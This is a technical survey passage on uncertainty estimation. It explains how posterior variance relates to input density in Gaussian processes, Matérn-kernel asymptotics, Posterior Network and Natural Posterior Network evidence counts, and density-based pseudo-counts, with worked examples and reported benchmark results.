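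They tested the variance as an outlier detector on ten datasets against five standard methods, including nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures. It was clearly best on four and tied for best on a fifth. On a dataset of glass samples, it scored 0.92 on the same scale as the house-number test, and the next best method scored 0.76. On a hepatitis dataset, it was the worst of the six, at 0.75. They chose the settings for their own method by searching for the ones that performed best, which probably inflated its scores.

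The variance was much less accurate as a quantitative density model. Queißer and colleagues drew samples from five Gaussian clusters and tried to recover the clusters from the shape of the variance around each of its low points. When the clusters were equally large, the recovered distribution had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.22 from the true one (zero is a perfect match), compared with 0.14 for a fitted Gaussian mixture. When some clusters had up to four times as many samples as others, the divergences were 0.51 and 0.18. The method could not recover the clusters' relative weights, and it represented heavier clusters as wider ones.

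Each training example adds a term to the inverse of the posterior covariance, much as it would add to a count, so Queißer and colleagues could also make the model forget examples by subtracting their terms. This worked when the examples to be removed resembled the training data. When they were more widely scattered, plain subtraction removed information that the training examples had never supplied and destroyed the model's representation of the remaining data, so the researchers had to use a more gradual procedure.

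A variance that follows density closely can still misstate the size of the errors. *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression* (Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee, 2023) compares the average predictive variance with the true average squared error for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, so that density is the same everywhere. When the examples far outnumber the features, the two quantities agree in the limit, but in simulations this took more data than many learning problems offer. When the features far outnumber the examples, whether they agree depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, and with little noise the predictive variance can be much larger than the true error.

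### Smooth kernels with many examples

Bins and straight lines are atypical cases of Gaussian processes. With most kernels, how much an example tells us about a point depends on its distance from that point, and the information from different examples overlaps. For a large class of kernels, density still determines the variance in the limit of many examples. Density here means the density of the raw inputs or fixed features that the kernel acts on.

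Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, proved this for leverage scores, which computer scientists use to choose a representative subset of a large dataset. For a Gaussian process, as for linear regression, an example's leverage is its posterior variance divided by the noise variance. The proof works with a quantity called the regularized Christoffel function,

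C(x) = the minimum of ∫ f(u)² p(u) du + λ‖f‖², over all functions f with f(x) = 1.

The first term is large if f is far from zero where the data are dense. The second uses the kernel's norm and is large if f is rough. In an empty region, f can be a broad, smooth bump that hardly overlaps with the data, so C is small. In a dense region, a broad bump would overlap with many examples, and the best compromise is a narrow spike, so C is larger. If λ = s²/N and an average over the training examples replaces the integral, the posterior variance is exactly λ/C(x). This variance is large where the function could be quite different at x without conflicting with much data or being rough.

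Pauwels and colleagues then let λ go to zero. Their result covers the Matérn kernels, a common family with a parameter ν that controls how smooth the functions are. (The kernel with ν = ½ is exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), whose functions are jagged.) In d dimensions, and written for the posterior variance, the law is

v(x) ≈ q · (s² / (N p(x)))^r, with r = 2ν / (2ν + d),

where q is a constant that depends only on the kernel and the dimension. The variance is therefore a power of the inverse density, and the power is always below one.

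An approximation by Chen and Yang (2021), in *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression*, makes it possible to see where the power comes from. A random function from a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the difference between inputs is a mixture of waves of all frequencies. Let m(ω) be the prior variance at frequency ω. In terms of the posterior variance, their formula is

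v(x) ≈ ∫ 1 / (1/m(ω) + N p(x)/s²) dω.

This is the formula for the bins applied at every frequency, with prior precision 1/m(ω) instead of a, and the number of examples per unit of volume, N p(x), instead of the count in the bin. Slow waves have a large prior variance, so the data soon dominate the prior and these waves' contribution to the posterior variance falls as 1/N. Fast waves have such a small prior variance that the data have hardly reduced it yet. As N grows, the data start to reduce the variance of faster and faster waves, and the total posterior variance falls more slowly than 1/N.

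With ν = ½ in one dimension, the power r is ½. For a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and evenly spaced examples, the formula gives a posterior variance of 0.022 with 100 examples per unit of length and 0.0071 with 1,000. Increasing the density tenfold therefore lowers the variance by a factor of 3.2, compared with about ten in the bins.

The power shrinks as the dimension grows. With ν = 5/2 it is 0.83 in one dimension, 0.33 in ten and just 0.0097 in 512, a plausible number of features for an image classifier. In 512 dimensions, then, a tenfold increase in density would lower the variance by about 2%. (Densities also vary far more in high dimensions. Halving all the distances between examples multiplies the density by 2⁵¹² and divides the variance by about 31.)

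The law's conditions are that the density is positive and continuous at x, the kernel depends only on the difference between inputs, and the prior variance of fast waves falls off as a power of the frequency. Pauwels and colleagues left open what happens at the edge of the data or where the density jumps. They proved that, for these kernels, C shrinks at least as fast as λ outside the region where data occur. The posterior variance there never goes to zero, however many examples there are elsewhere. It also cannot exceed the prior variance, whereas one over the density is infinite.

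The squared-exponential kernel does not meet the condition on fast waves, because the prior variance of those waves falls off faster than any power of their frequency. Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that their result fails for this kernel. In their simulations with a density that jumps between levels, the jumps affected the variance well beyond their immediate neighbourhood, which did not happen with Matérn kernels. This is probably because functions drawn from the squared-exponential prior are so smooth that knowing one exactly on a short interval would in principle determine it everywhere, so distant data never become entirely irrelevant.

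A Gaussian process is also fitted to a finite number of examples rather than a continuous density. Pauwels and colleagues show that a random sample can stand in for the density if λ²√N is large, but with λ = s²/N it goes to zero as N grows. Chen and Yang give a sharper bound for Matérn kernels. With λ = s²/N and randomly drawn examples, it guarantees that the relative error vanishes if ν is greater than d/2 (greater than 3/2 in one dimension). For 512 features, this guarantee would require ν above 256, which makes the kernel far smoother than those people normally use. Chen and Yang also assume that the dimension is fixed or grows very slowly with the number of examples.

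The approximation can be good when there are few dimensions. Chen and Yang estimated the density of three real datasets, with about 10,000 to 18,000 examples each, and used it to compute leverage scores for the kernel with ν = ½. They scaled both the estimated and the exact scores to add up to one. For 90% of the examples, the ratio of the two was between 0.87 and 1.13 on one dataset, 0.79 and 1.21 on another, and 0.77 and 1.26 on the third. Giving every example the same score, which ignores density, led to ranges of 0.64 to 1.40, 0.72 to 1.33 and 0.53 to 1.63. Density thus accounts for much of the variation in the variance, though not all of it. Because they scaled the scores, Chen and Yang did not test the overall size of the variance, and they used only the training examples, not unfamiliar inputs. On synthetic data, the absolute errors were largest in small clusters and near the edge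 of the data, where the approximation is most needed for finding unfamiliar inputs.

### Ten observations in the same place

With few examples, or examples that are bunched together, density may not predict variance at all. The Gaussian process in the preceding section has a squared-exponential kernel, a length scale and prior variance of 1, and a noise variance of 0.1. Suppose it has a thousand examples, with either one or ten at 0 and nearly all the others very far away.

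A kernel density estimate places a bump on every example and averages the bumps. At distance 1 from the cluster, the estimate is ten times as high with ten examples at 0 as with one. But the posterior variance there falls only from 0.666 to 0.636. With n examples at 0 it is

v = 1 − e⁻¹ / (1 + 0.1/n),

which never goes below 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.632. More observations at 0 can only average out the noise in the function's value at 0. Even if that value were known exactly, it would explain just 37% of the variance at distance 1. The effective count there rises only from 0.050 to 0.057, and its limit is 0.058.

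Density can also rank points in the wrong order. Suppose one point is at distance 1 from the ten examples, and another has a single example exactly on it and no others nearby. If the bumps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the first point has six times the density of the second but also seven times the variance (0.636 against 0.091).

Narrower bumps would put these two points in the right order but cause mistakes elsewhere. A third point, halfway between two examples each 0.5 away, has a variance of 0.087. This is slightly lower than the variance at the second point, which has one example on it, because two observations on opposite sides determine a smooth function well. The density is higher at the third point than at the second only if the bumps have a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If the cluster at distance 1 from the first point has twenty examples instead of ten, the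 density is lower at the first point than at the second only if the standard deviation is below 0.41. No single width of Gaussian bump then ranks all three points correctly.

All of this is consistent with the limiting law, even apart from the choice of kernel. The law requires a positive density at x itself, so that new examples keep arriving closer to x. In the ten-observation case, all the nearby examples are at one location, and adding more there never puts an example closer to x.

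The table lists the cases by the three kinds of agreement. N is the number of examples, p is the density named in the first column, and μ is the mean of the features.

| Case | Order | Value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins of equal volume V, histogram density | Agree | v = 1/(a + bNVp) | In occupied bins, v falls like one over the count NVp |
| Linear regression, Gaussian centred at the origin | Agree | v = (2s²/N) · log(p(0)/p(z)) | v falls as 1/N, but the density does not supply this factor |
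| Linear regression with an intercept and no prior, Gaussian centred at the mean | Agree | v = s²/N + (2s²/(N − 1)) · log(p(μ)/p(z)) | As in the row above |
| Linear regression, density estimate with several peaks | Can disagree | No general formula | v falls as 1/N even in gaps between clusters |
| Logistic regression, Gaussian that counts all examples equally | Can disagree | No general formula | Depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on N |
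| Matérn kernel, positive and continuous density, many examples | Agree in the limit | v ≈ q · (s²/(Np))^r | v falls as N to the power −r, more slowly than one over the count |
| Squared-exponential kernel, few or bunched examples | Can disagree | No general formula | v can level off while the count keeps growing |

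## How posterior networks turn densities into evidence counts

Posterior networks convert the density at an input's features into a number of observations, add that number to a prior count, and calculate the variance from the total. This design links density to variance by a known formula. In the earlier cases, the Bayesian model came first, and the question was whether a density could predict its posterior variance.

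*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) proposed the method for classification, as a replacement for an earlier design called the prior network. A prior network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution directly and needs two kinds of training data. For familiar inputs, the target parameter is large (such as 100) for the correct class and 1 for every other class. For deliberately unfamiliar inputs, the target is 1 for all classes.

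Charpentier and colleagues objected that nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar, and that nothing limits the parameters a prior network predicts for inputs that resemble neither its familiar nor its unfamiliar training examples. They trained a prior network on handwritten digits, with random noise as the unfamiliar data, and it became more confident as inputs moved away from the digits.

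### From features to a Dirichlet distribution

In a Posterior Network, an encoder turns the input x into a short feature vector z, with six features in most of the original experiments. A separate normalizing flow for each class c then gives the density p(z | c).

A normalizing flow is an invertible function that maps z to a point u, which is modeled as following a standard Gaussian distribution. The density at z is the Gaussian density at u multiplied by the factor by which the function stretches volume near z. For example, with a single feature and u = 2(z − 3), the density at z = 3 is 2 × 0.399, or about 0.80. The stretching factor keeps the total probability at one, so putting more probability in one region of z leaves less for the rest.

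Posterior Network uses radial flows, in which each layer pulls points towards a centre or pushes them away from it. Several layers in a row can produce a fairly irregular density. The flows have only 80 parameters per class, while the largest encoder in the first comparisons had 138 million.

The evidence for class c is the number of training examples in that class, N_c, times the class's density at z:

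e_c = N_c · p(z | c).

The network adds a prior count of 1 to the evidence count e_c for each class c, so the parameters of the output Dirichlet distribution are a_c = 1 + e_c. The predicted probability of class c is a_c/a₀, where a₀ is the sum of all the parameters.

This is the usual Dirichlet update with e_c in place of an observed count. But nobody has observed e_c labels at this input, and e_c need not be a whole number. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), which also gets its counts from an encoder and flows, calls these counts virtual observations. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) points out that posterior networks predict the pseudo-counts directly and so bypass the explicit Bayesian update.

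### An example with two classes

Suppose there are 600 training examples of class 1 and 400 of class 2. At some input, the class densities are 0.05 and 0.01, so the evidence is 600 × 0.05 = 30 for class 1 and 400 × 0.01 = 4 for class 2. The Dirichlet parameters are 31 and 5, and the predicted probability of class 1 is 31/36, or 0.86. With two classes the Dirichlet is a Beta distribution, so the coin formula from the first section gives a posterior variance of 0.86 × 0.14 / 37, or 0.0032. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same variance to measure uncertainty, with "inlier" and "outlier" as the two classes.

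| Densities of classes 1 and 2 | Evidence | Probability of class 1 | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 30 and 4 | 0.86 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 and 0.075 | 30 and 30 | 0.50 | 0.0040 |
| 0.001 and almost 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.066 |
| Almost 0 for both | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The second and fourth inputs have the same predicted probability for different reasons. The second lies where the classes overlap, so its label is ambiguous even though there is plenty of evidence. The fourth is far from all the training features, so the output has returned to the prior.

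As with coins, the count and the variance can rank inputs differently when the predicted probabilities differ. The second input has more total evidence than the first (60 against 34) but also has a higher variance. Charpentier and colleagues avoided this problem by using the total a₀ as their score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *probly* (2026), which includes Posterior Network among its baselines, uses vacuity, the number of classes divided by a₀. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as the total evidence grows, whatever the predicted probability.

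Now let C be the number of classes and N the total number of training examples, and write p(z) for the density of all the classes together, weighted by their sizes. The total evidence is then N p(z), and the variance of a class probability π is

v = π(1 − π) / (N p(z) + C + 1).

This is close to the formula for bins, except that Posterior Network leaves out the bin's volume. In effect, it counts examples in one unit of volume, so rescaling the features changes the evidence.

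The predicted probability is a weighted average of the prior's 1/C and the share of the evidence for the class. The prior has weight C/(C + N p(z)), which is 2/36 in the first row. The prior can dominate the prediction when there are more classes or less evidence. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes a familiar input with evidence of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for three classes. The first class has 83% of the evidence, but its predicted probability is only 1.1/3.12, or 0.35. In another of the paper's examples, an input has evidence of 10 for the first of ten classes and none for the others, and the first class gets a probability of 11/20, or 0.55. The usefulness of the output therefore depends on the absolute size of the densities, and not just on which is the largest.

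### Why the densities must integrate to one

Each class density integrates to one over feature space, so the evidence for class c integrates to N_c, and the evidence for all classes integrates to N. Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. Because the total is fixed, the model can add evidence near the training features only by removing it elsewhere.

Suppose a class has 600 examples and a single feature that ranges from 0 to 10. The flow's density must integrate to 1, so the evidence must integrate to 600 over that range. If the flow spreads its density evenly, the evidence is 60 everywhere. If the evidence rises to 120 between 0 and 5, it has to fall to zero between 5 and 10. Training rewards evidence only where there are training examples, but this constraint lowers it in the gaps, so a Posterior Network can be trained without examples of unfamiliar inputs. A network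 that outputs its counts directly has no such constraint, so training can raise the evidence at familiar and unfamiliar inputs together.

However, the budget applies to feature space, not to the inputs. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar photograph the same features as a training photograph, both get the same evidence. Any number of photographs can share those features without using more of the budget. The budget also doesn't limit the evidence at a single point, because a density can be arbitrarily high over a small enough volume.

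### Training the encoder and the flows together

For a training example with correct class y, the loss is

L = ψ(a₀) − ψ(a_y) − λH.

The first two terms are the expected cross-entropy, the average of −log π_y over the output Dirichlet distribution, where π_y is the probability of the correct class. ψ is the digamma function. For whole numbers, ψ(m) − ψ(n) is 1/n + 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(m − 1). H is the entropy of the Dirichlet, which is highest when the distribution is uniform, and λ is a weight. As *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) explains, the cross-entropy term pushes the Dirichlet towards a single point at the correct label, while the entropy term counteracts this.

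In the two-class example with parameters 31 and 5, the expected cross-entropy is 1/31 + … + 1/35, or 0.152, if class 1 is correct. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the predicted probability and is −log(31/36), or 0.150. If class 2 is correct, the expected cross-entropy is 2.06 and the ordinary cross-entropy is 1.97. The difference is largest when there is little evidence. With no evidence, the expected cross-entropy is 1, while ordinary cross-entropy for a probability of one half is 0.69.

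If λ were 1, the loss would be the standard objective for approximating a Bayesian posterior by variational inference with a uniform prior. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001 and found that the results were fairly insensitive to it. In the example the entropy is −1.49, so at this weight it adds 0.000015 to a loss of 0.152. The loss therefore does almost nothing to limit the evidence for the correct class, which is limited mainly by the budget.

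Training adjusts the encoder and all the flows together to reduce this loss. The flows therefore get whatever parameters help classify the training examples, whereas ordinary density estimation chooses the parameters that make the training features most probable. The encoder can also move the features to where the flows already have high density. To make this easier, the researchers added batch normalization after the encoder, which gives each feature a standard mean and spread. They also tried training an ordinary classifier first and then fitting only the flows to its features.

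### One flow for every kind of prediction

A separate flow for each class becomes expensive when there are many classes, and it only works for classification. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, removed both restrictions by separating how much evidence there is from what it favours. A single flow gives the density p(z) of the features, and the evidence is

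n = N_H · p(z),

where N_H is a certainty budget that the designer chooses. A linear decoder (one layer of weighted sums, with a simple conversion of the outputs where necessary) takes the same features and predicts a vector χ, which describes what the n pseudo-observations look like on average.

The update then works for any distribution in the exponential family, which includes the usual distributions for classes, real-valued measurements and counts of events. For all of these, a few averages contain everything that the data reveal about the unknown parameters. If the prior is worth n₀ observations with averages χ₀, the posterior has

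n_post = n₀ + n and χ_post = (n₀χ₀ + nχ) / (n₀ + n).

For classification, χ is the vector of class probabilities. The prior has n₀ = C and gives every class a probability of 1/C, equivalent to Posterior Network's prior count of 1 per class. In the two-class example, total evidence of 34 with class probabilities of 30/34 and 4/34 gives (1 + 30)/36 = 0.86 again. In Posterior Network the flows must classify the input, because the ratio of the class densities determines the prediction, whereas here the decoder classifies it and the flow supplies only the total evidence.

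For event counts, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, χ is the expected rate. The prior in the original experiments had a rate of 1 and counted as one observation. If the decoder predicts a rate of 50 and the evidence is 9, the posterior rate is (1 + 9 × 50)/10, or 45.1, and the variance of that rate is 45.1/10, or about 4.5.

### Regression with unknown noise

For real-valued labels with Gaussian noise, the network treats both the mean μ and the noise variance as unknown. The decoder predicts two averages, χ₁ for the label and χ₂ for its square, and the network combines them with the prior's averages. The posterior is a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, a joint distribution over μ and the noise variance. Let w be the posterior value of χ₂ − χ₁², the variance of all the pseudo-observations together. Ulmer and colleagues' formulas for this distribution imply that the posterior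 variance of μ is w/(n_post − 2) and that the expected noise variance is n_post times as large.

The prior in the experiments was worth one observation, with an average of 0 and an average square of 100, for labels rescaled to a standard range. Suppose the decoder predicts a mean of 1 and an average square of 1.25, which implies a noise variance of 0.25:

| Evidence n | Predicted mean | Expected noise variance | Posterior variance of the mean |
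|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.000026 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 0.013 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 12.9 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

For large n, the variance of the mean is close to the noise variance divided by n, as in a Gaussian process with n observations at the same input. With less evidence, the two models differ. The Gaussian processes of the earlier sections have a fixed noise variance, whereas here the noise estimate rises as the evidence falls, because the prior's average square of 100 has more weight. Low density therefore increases the supposedly aleatoric uncertainty too, and the variance of the mean falls faster than one over the count as evidence grows. Going from an evidence of 99 to 9,999 multiplies the count by about a hundred but divides the variance by about 490.

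A Gaussian process also returns to a finite prior variance far from the data. With the prior in this example, the variance of the mean is infinite whenever n is 1 or less, so it can't rank inputs with that little evidence. Charpentier and colleagues used the evidence itself as their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### Choosing the size of the budget

In Posterior Network, the budget is the number of training examples. Charpentier and colleagues found that this could cause numerical problems when there are many features, because densities become tiny. If H features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the average density at a randomly drawn feature vector is 1/(4π)^(H/2), which is 0.0063 for 4 features and 1.6 billionths for 16. With 40,000 training examples, the average evidence is 253 for 4 features and 0.00006 for 16. In a ten-class problem the prior is worth ten observations, so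 evidence of 0.00006 would not noticeably change the prediction. Training has to concentrate the features into a much smaller volume before the output can move away from the prior.

Their solution was to let the budget grow exponentially with the number of features. They tried e^(H/2), e^H and (4π)^(H/2), the last of which makes the average evidence exactly 1 for standard Gaussian features. They compared these with a budget of 1 and with the number of training examples. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four choices of flow for each entry:

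| Budget N_H | 4 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43–54% | 83–85% | 10–86% |
| Number of training examples | 86–88% | 86–88% | 86–88% |
| e^(H/2) | 61–69% | 87–88% | 86–88% |
| e^H | 72–84% | 88% | 88% |
| (4π)^(H/2) | 78–86% | 88% | 88% |

The researchers concluded that budgets that depend on the number of features are more stable. The table supports this for 16 and 32 features, though the gain over a budget based on the number of examples is at most a couple of percentage points. With 4 features, the budget based on the number of examples does better. The three exponential budgets are then only 7, 55 and 158, compared with roughly 40,000 training examples, and accuracy falls as the budget shrinks. One network with 32 features and a budget of 1 never moved away from the prior, and its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

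Ulmer and colleagues give another version of the budget, (2π)^(H/2) × √(H + 1). With it, the evidence at the peak of a standard Gaussian is √(H + 1), which is about 4 for 16 features.

The exponential budgets don't depend on the number of training examples, so if the features and their density stay the same, a network trained on a thousand examples has as much evidence at every input as one trained on a million. In Posterior Network, the evidence grows in proportion to the data, as a count should. *Natural Posterior Network* gives up this property to keep the evidence at a workable size. *probly* keeps the class counts as the budget in its version of Posterior Network, with 6 features for CIFAR-10 and 16 for the much larger ImageNet.

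The later method also brings back some ordinary density estimation. For most datasets, Charpentier and colleagues fitted the flow to the features by maximum likelihood before joint training, and again afterwards with the rest of the network frozen. After this final fit, p(z) estimates the feature density in the usual sense.

### Evidence far from the data

The budget forces the evidence to be low in most of feature space, but it doesn't determine the evidence at a given input. Charpentier and colleagues proved that the evidence vanishes for almost all inputs extremely far from the origin. For almost every input x, the feature density of the scaled input δx goes to zero as δ grows to infinity, and so does the evidence.

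The theorem applies to encoders with ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and in each region the features are a linear function of the input plus a constant, z = Vx + a. As δ grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on its features move in a straight line at a constant rate. The theorem assumes that the rows of V are linearly independent, so for almost every x the features move and eventually pass beyond any fixed distance. It also assumes that the density has bounded derivatives. A density that integrates to one over the whole space has a finite integral along almost every such line, and because its slope is bounded, it must go to zero along that line. For radial flows and mixtures of Gaussians, the researchers proved directly that the density vanishes far from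 the origin.

This rules out the behaviour they had criticized in prior networks, where confidence could grow without limit away from the data. But the result holds in the limit and gives no rate, so it doesn't determine how far an input must be from the data before its evidence becomes small, and it guarantees nothing for a novel input of ordinary magnitude. For example, a photograph of an animal outside the training classes has pixel values in the same range as the training photographs. Multiplying those values by a large enough number would lower the evidence, but the result would no longer be a photograph.

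The theorem also does not prevent two quite different inputs from having the same features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and one of the encoders reduces them to 16 features. Within the region around a training image, the image can therefore change in at least 3,056 independent directions without affecting its features, and hence its evidence. The words "almost every x" exclude these directions from the theorem because they make up a vanishingly small share of all directions, but a novel image can still differ from a training image mainly along them. Charpentier and colleagues mention that if the task is to classify the shapes of objects, the features may contain nothing about colour, and the network will then probably fail to detect a change in colour.

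### The original experiments

Charpentier and colleagues tested Posterior Network on two tables of measurements and two image collections, with five random splits of each. Their main test was whether unfamiliar inputs got less total evidence than familiar ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of familiar inputs in the test set, so scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

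One test of Posterior Network used Sensorless Drive, a dataset of measurements from electric motors, with two of the eleven classes removed from training to serve as the unfamiliar inputs. Posterior Network scored 88.7, compared with 50.6 for an ensemble of ten networks, 40.6 for dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off, and 38.1 for the better of two prior networks. On the remaining classes, the ensemble was slightly more accurate than Posterior Network, at 99.4% against 98.0%.

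Networks trained on handwritten digits had to tell them apart from Japanese characters. Posterior Network scored 94.6, compared with 53.8 for a prior network trained with random noise and 78.1 for one trained with pictures of clothing as its unfamiliar data. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and photographs of house numbers were the unfamiliar data, Posterior Network scored 77.7 and dropout scored 53.6; both used the same kind of encoder. This comparison did not include ensembles.

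The researchers also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. On Segment, a dataset describing small areas of outdoor images, a version without flows scored 35.5 at detecting a class they had left out, compared with 98.1 for the full method. Its accuracy was only about three percentage points lower, so most of the drop came from how it assigned evidence to unfamiliar inputs. On Sensorless Drive, the score fell from 88.7 to 31.2, but that result is harder to interpret because accuracy also fell, from 98% to 55%. Training the encoder before the flows gave a lower score than joint training on Sensorless Drive (71.8) but a higher one on Segment (99.9), so joint training is not essential to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

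With all four encoders tested, the highest predicted class probability separated the unfamiliar house-number images from CIFAR-10 better than the total evidence did. With the best-performing encoder, the class probability scored 80.2 and the evidence 77.7. With the simplest, they scored 72.2 and 57.7. The class probability contains some of the same information as the evidence, because it moves towards one tenth when the evidence is low.

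Charpentier and colleagues then compared the two kinds of posterior network with each other, and with dropout and ensembles of five networks. These are the scores for epistemic uncertainty:

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Dropout | Ensemble | Posterior Network | Natural Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive, two classes left out | 32.6 | 32.6 | 92.6 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 73.1 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
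| CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 and images with unscaled pixel values | 49.7 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 94.9 |

The unscaled images have pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of the 0 to 1 the network expects. Of these tests, the one with unscaled images is closest to what the theorem describes, and both posterior networks did well on it. On images with pixel values in the expected range, their advantage was small or absent, and the ensemble was better at detecting house numbers. The ensemble was also more accurate on CIFAR-10, at 90.0% against 87.9% for the Natural Posterior Network, but took almost five times as long to process a batch of images. The Natural Posterior Network uses one flow instead of ten, which made it about 15% faster than Posterior Network.

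For regression, the researchers trained models to predict hourly bicycle rentals from summer data and treated the other seasons as unfamiliar. The Natural Posterior Network scored 55.0 for winter, 27.8 for autumn and 23.3 for spring, and the ensemble scored 42.5, 22.0 and 21.3. The network's typical prediction error was slightly larger, at 49.9 rentals against the ensemble's 48.0. The researchers also compared it with dropout and evidential regression in a single run on estimating depth in photographs of rooms. Evidential regression outputs the parameters of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution directly. The Natural Posterior Network scored 93.2 at recognizing street scenes as unfamiliar, against 84.9 for dropout and 62.7 for evidential regression. Its depth errors were just under 30 cm, about the same as evidential regression's, while dropout's were 47 cm.

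Ulmer and colleagues judged that the two posterior networks had the best image classification results of the surveyed networks that output such distributions. But they cautioned that differences in datasets and evaluation methods make fair comparisons hard.

The detection scores also depend heavily on the settings. For CIFAR-10 with 16 features, Charpentier and colleagues report results for twenty combinations of budget and flow. Accuracy ranged only from 83% to 88%, but the score for detecting house numbers ranged from 56 to 78. The 77.8 in the table above is the highest of the twenty, so someone who chose the settings by accuracy alone could expect a lower score.

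## Whether the evidence behaves like a number of observations

A posterior network adds its evidence to a prior count of one per class, as if the evidence were a number of labels seen at the input. An actual count of observations does not depend on the units of the inputs, and it grows as data accumulate. The network's evidence, however, depends on those units because it uses a density as a count, and it can fail to grow with more data, mainly because of the loss function.

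### Observations per unit of volume

Posterior Network measures evidence in examples per unit of volume in feature space, much as population density is measured in people per square kilometre. The formula does not multiply this density by a volume to get a count.

Halving the value of every feature in a six-feature network shrinks the volume that the training features occupy by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, so the density and the evidence become 64 times as high everywhere. The flows can adapt to the new coordinates exactly, and the ratios between the class densities stay the same. The predicted probabilities still change, although the network has learned nothing. In a ten-class problem, an input with evidence of 1 for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of 2/11, or 0.18. After the halving, the evidence is 64 and the probability is 65/74, or 0.88.

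The change of units leaves the ranking by total evidence intact, but it can reverse the ranking by posterior variance. Here are two inputs in a two-class problem:

| | Evidence | Posterior variance | Evidence after halving the features | Posterior variance after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 and 0 | 0.056 | 64 and 0 | 0.0002 |
| Input B | 2 and 2 | 0.036 | 128 and 128 | 0.0010 |

Input A has the higher variance before the evidence is increased and the lower variance afterwards. At first, the prior dominates A's prediction, so the predicted probability is fairly close to one half. When the evidence is larger, the same observations favour one class almost exclusively.

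The certainty budget doesn't prevent this, because the evidence integrates to N both before and after the change. The volume shrinks and the density rises by the same factor.

Batch normalization gives some protection, because halving the encoder's outputs then has no effect on the features that reach the flows. Standard batch normalization then multiplies each feature by a learned scale, however, so the scale can still change unless the designer switches this step off. Batch normalization also fixes only the overall spread of each feature, and the features can still concentrate in a small part of the space. Suppose each class forms a Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of six features. The class density at the centre is then about 4,000. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 may make classification easier, but it also raises the density to about 258,000, again a factor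 of 64, without adding any observations. The class centres need to move apart by only 0.4% to keep the overall spread at one.

The budget N_H in Charpentier and colleagues' *Natural Posterior Network* can be read as a choice of neighbourhood, since N_H · p(z) equals N · p(z) times a volume of N_H/N, where N is the number of examples. With 16 features, 40,000 examples and a budget of (4π)⁸, the volume is about 15,500 units. With 400,000 examples it is about 1,550, so the tenfold decrease in volume cancels the tenfold increase in data.

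A Gaussian process doesn't have this problem with units, because its kernel contains a length scale. Halving the inputs and the length scale together leaves every posterior variance and effective count unchanged.

### A pseudo-count that needs no volume

The pseudo-count from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gets around the missing volume, because it depends on how much one more observation of a state would raise the state's probability, from ρ to ρ′:

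N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

The researchers defined this for discrete states, which have probabilities and no volumes. For continuous features, ρ and ρ′ are densities, and the factor 1 − ρ′ no longer makes sense because a density can exceed one. But the paper also gives an approximation for small ρ′, which is equivalent to

N ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1).

This contains only the ratio of two densities at the same point. Halving six features multiplies both densities by 64, and the factor cancels.

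In a kernel density estimate, the width of the bump placed on each example sets the volume that turns a density into a count. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with one feature, each with a Gaussian bump of standard deviation 0.1, and the density at some point is 0.08. Multiplying the density by the number of examples, N, gives 80. One more example at that point would raise the density to 0.0839, so the pseudo-count is about 20. The bump's width makes it 3.99 high at its centre, and dividing 80 by 3.99 also gives about 20. If the feature values and the bump widths are both halved, N times the density doubles to 160, but the pseudo-count is still about 20.

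This makes the count independent of units, but it still depends on how widely the density model generalizes. Bumps twice as wide would give a pseudo-count of about 40 if the density is roughly level nearby. A density model does not measure how quickly the right label changes with the input, so its neighbourhoods may be wrong for prediction.

The density model must also learn at the right speed. Observing a state must not lower its probability, and the effect of each new observation must shrink in proportion to 1/n. The paper illustrates this with a model that moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. The pseudo-count of a state is then ρ(1/α − 1). If α is 1/n, this is almost equal to the true count. If α is n to the power −2/3, the probabilities still converge to the right values, but after a million observations a state with a probability of 0.01 has a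 pseudo-count of only 100, although its true count is about 10,000. With a constant α of 0.001, no pseudo-count can exceed 999. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applies the method to a neural density model of images, also notes that the learning rate must decay over time.

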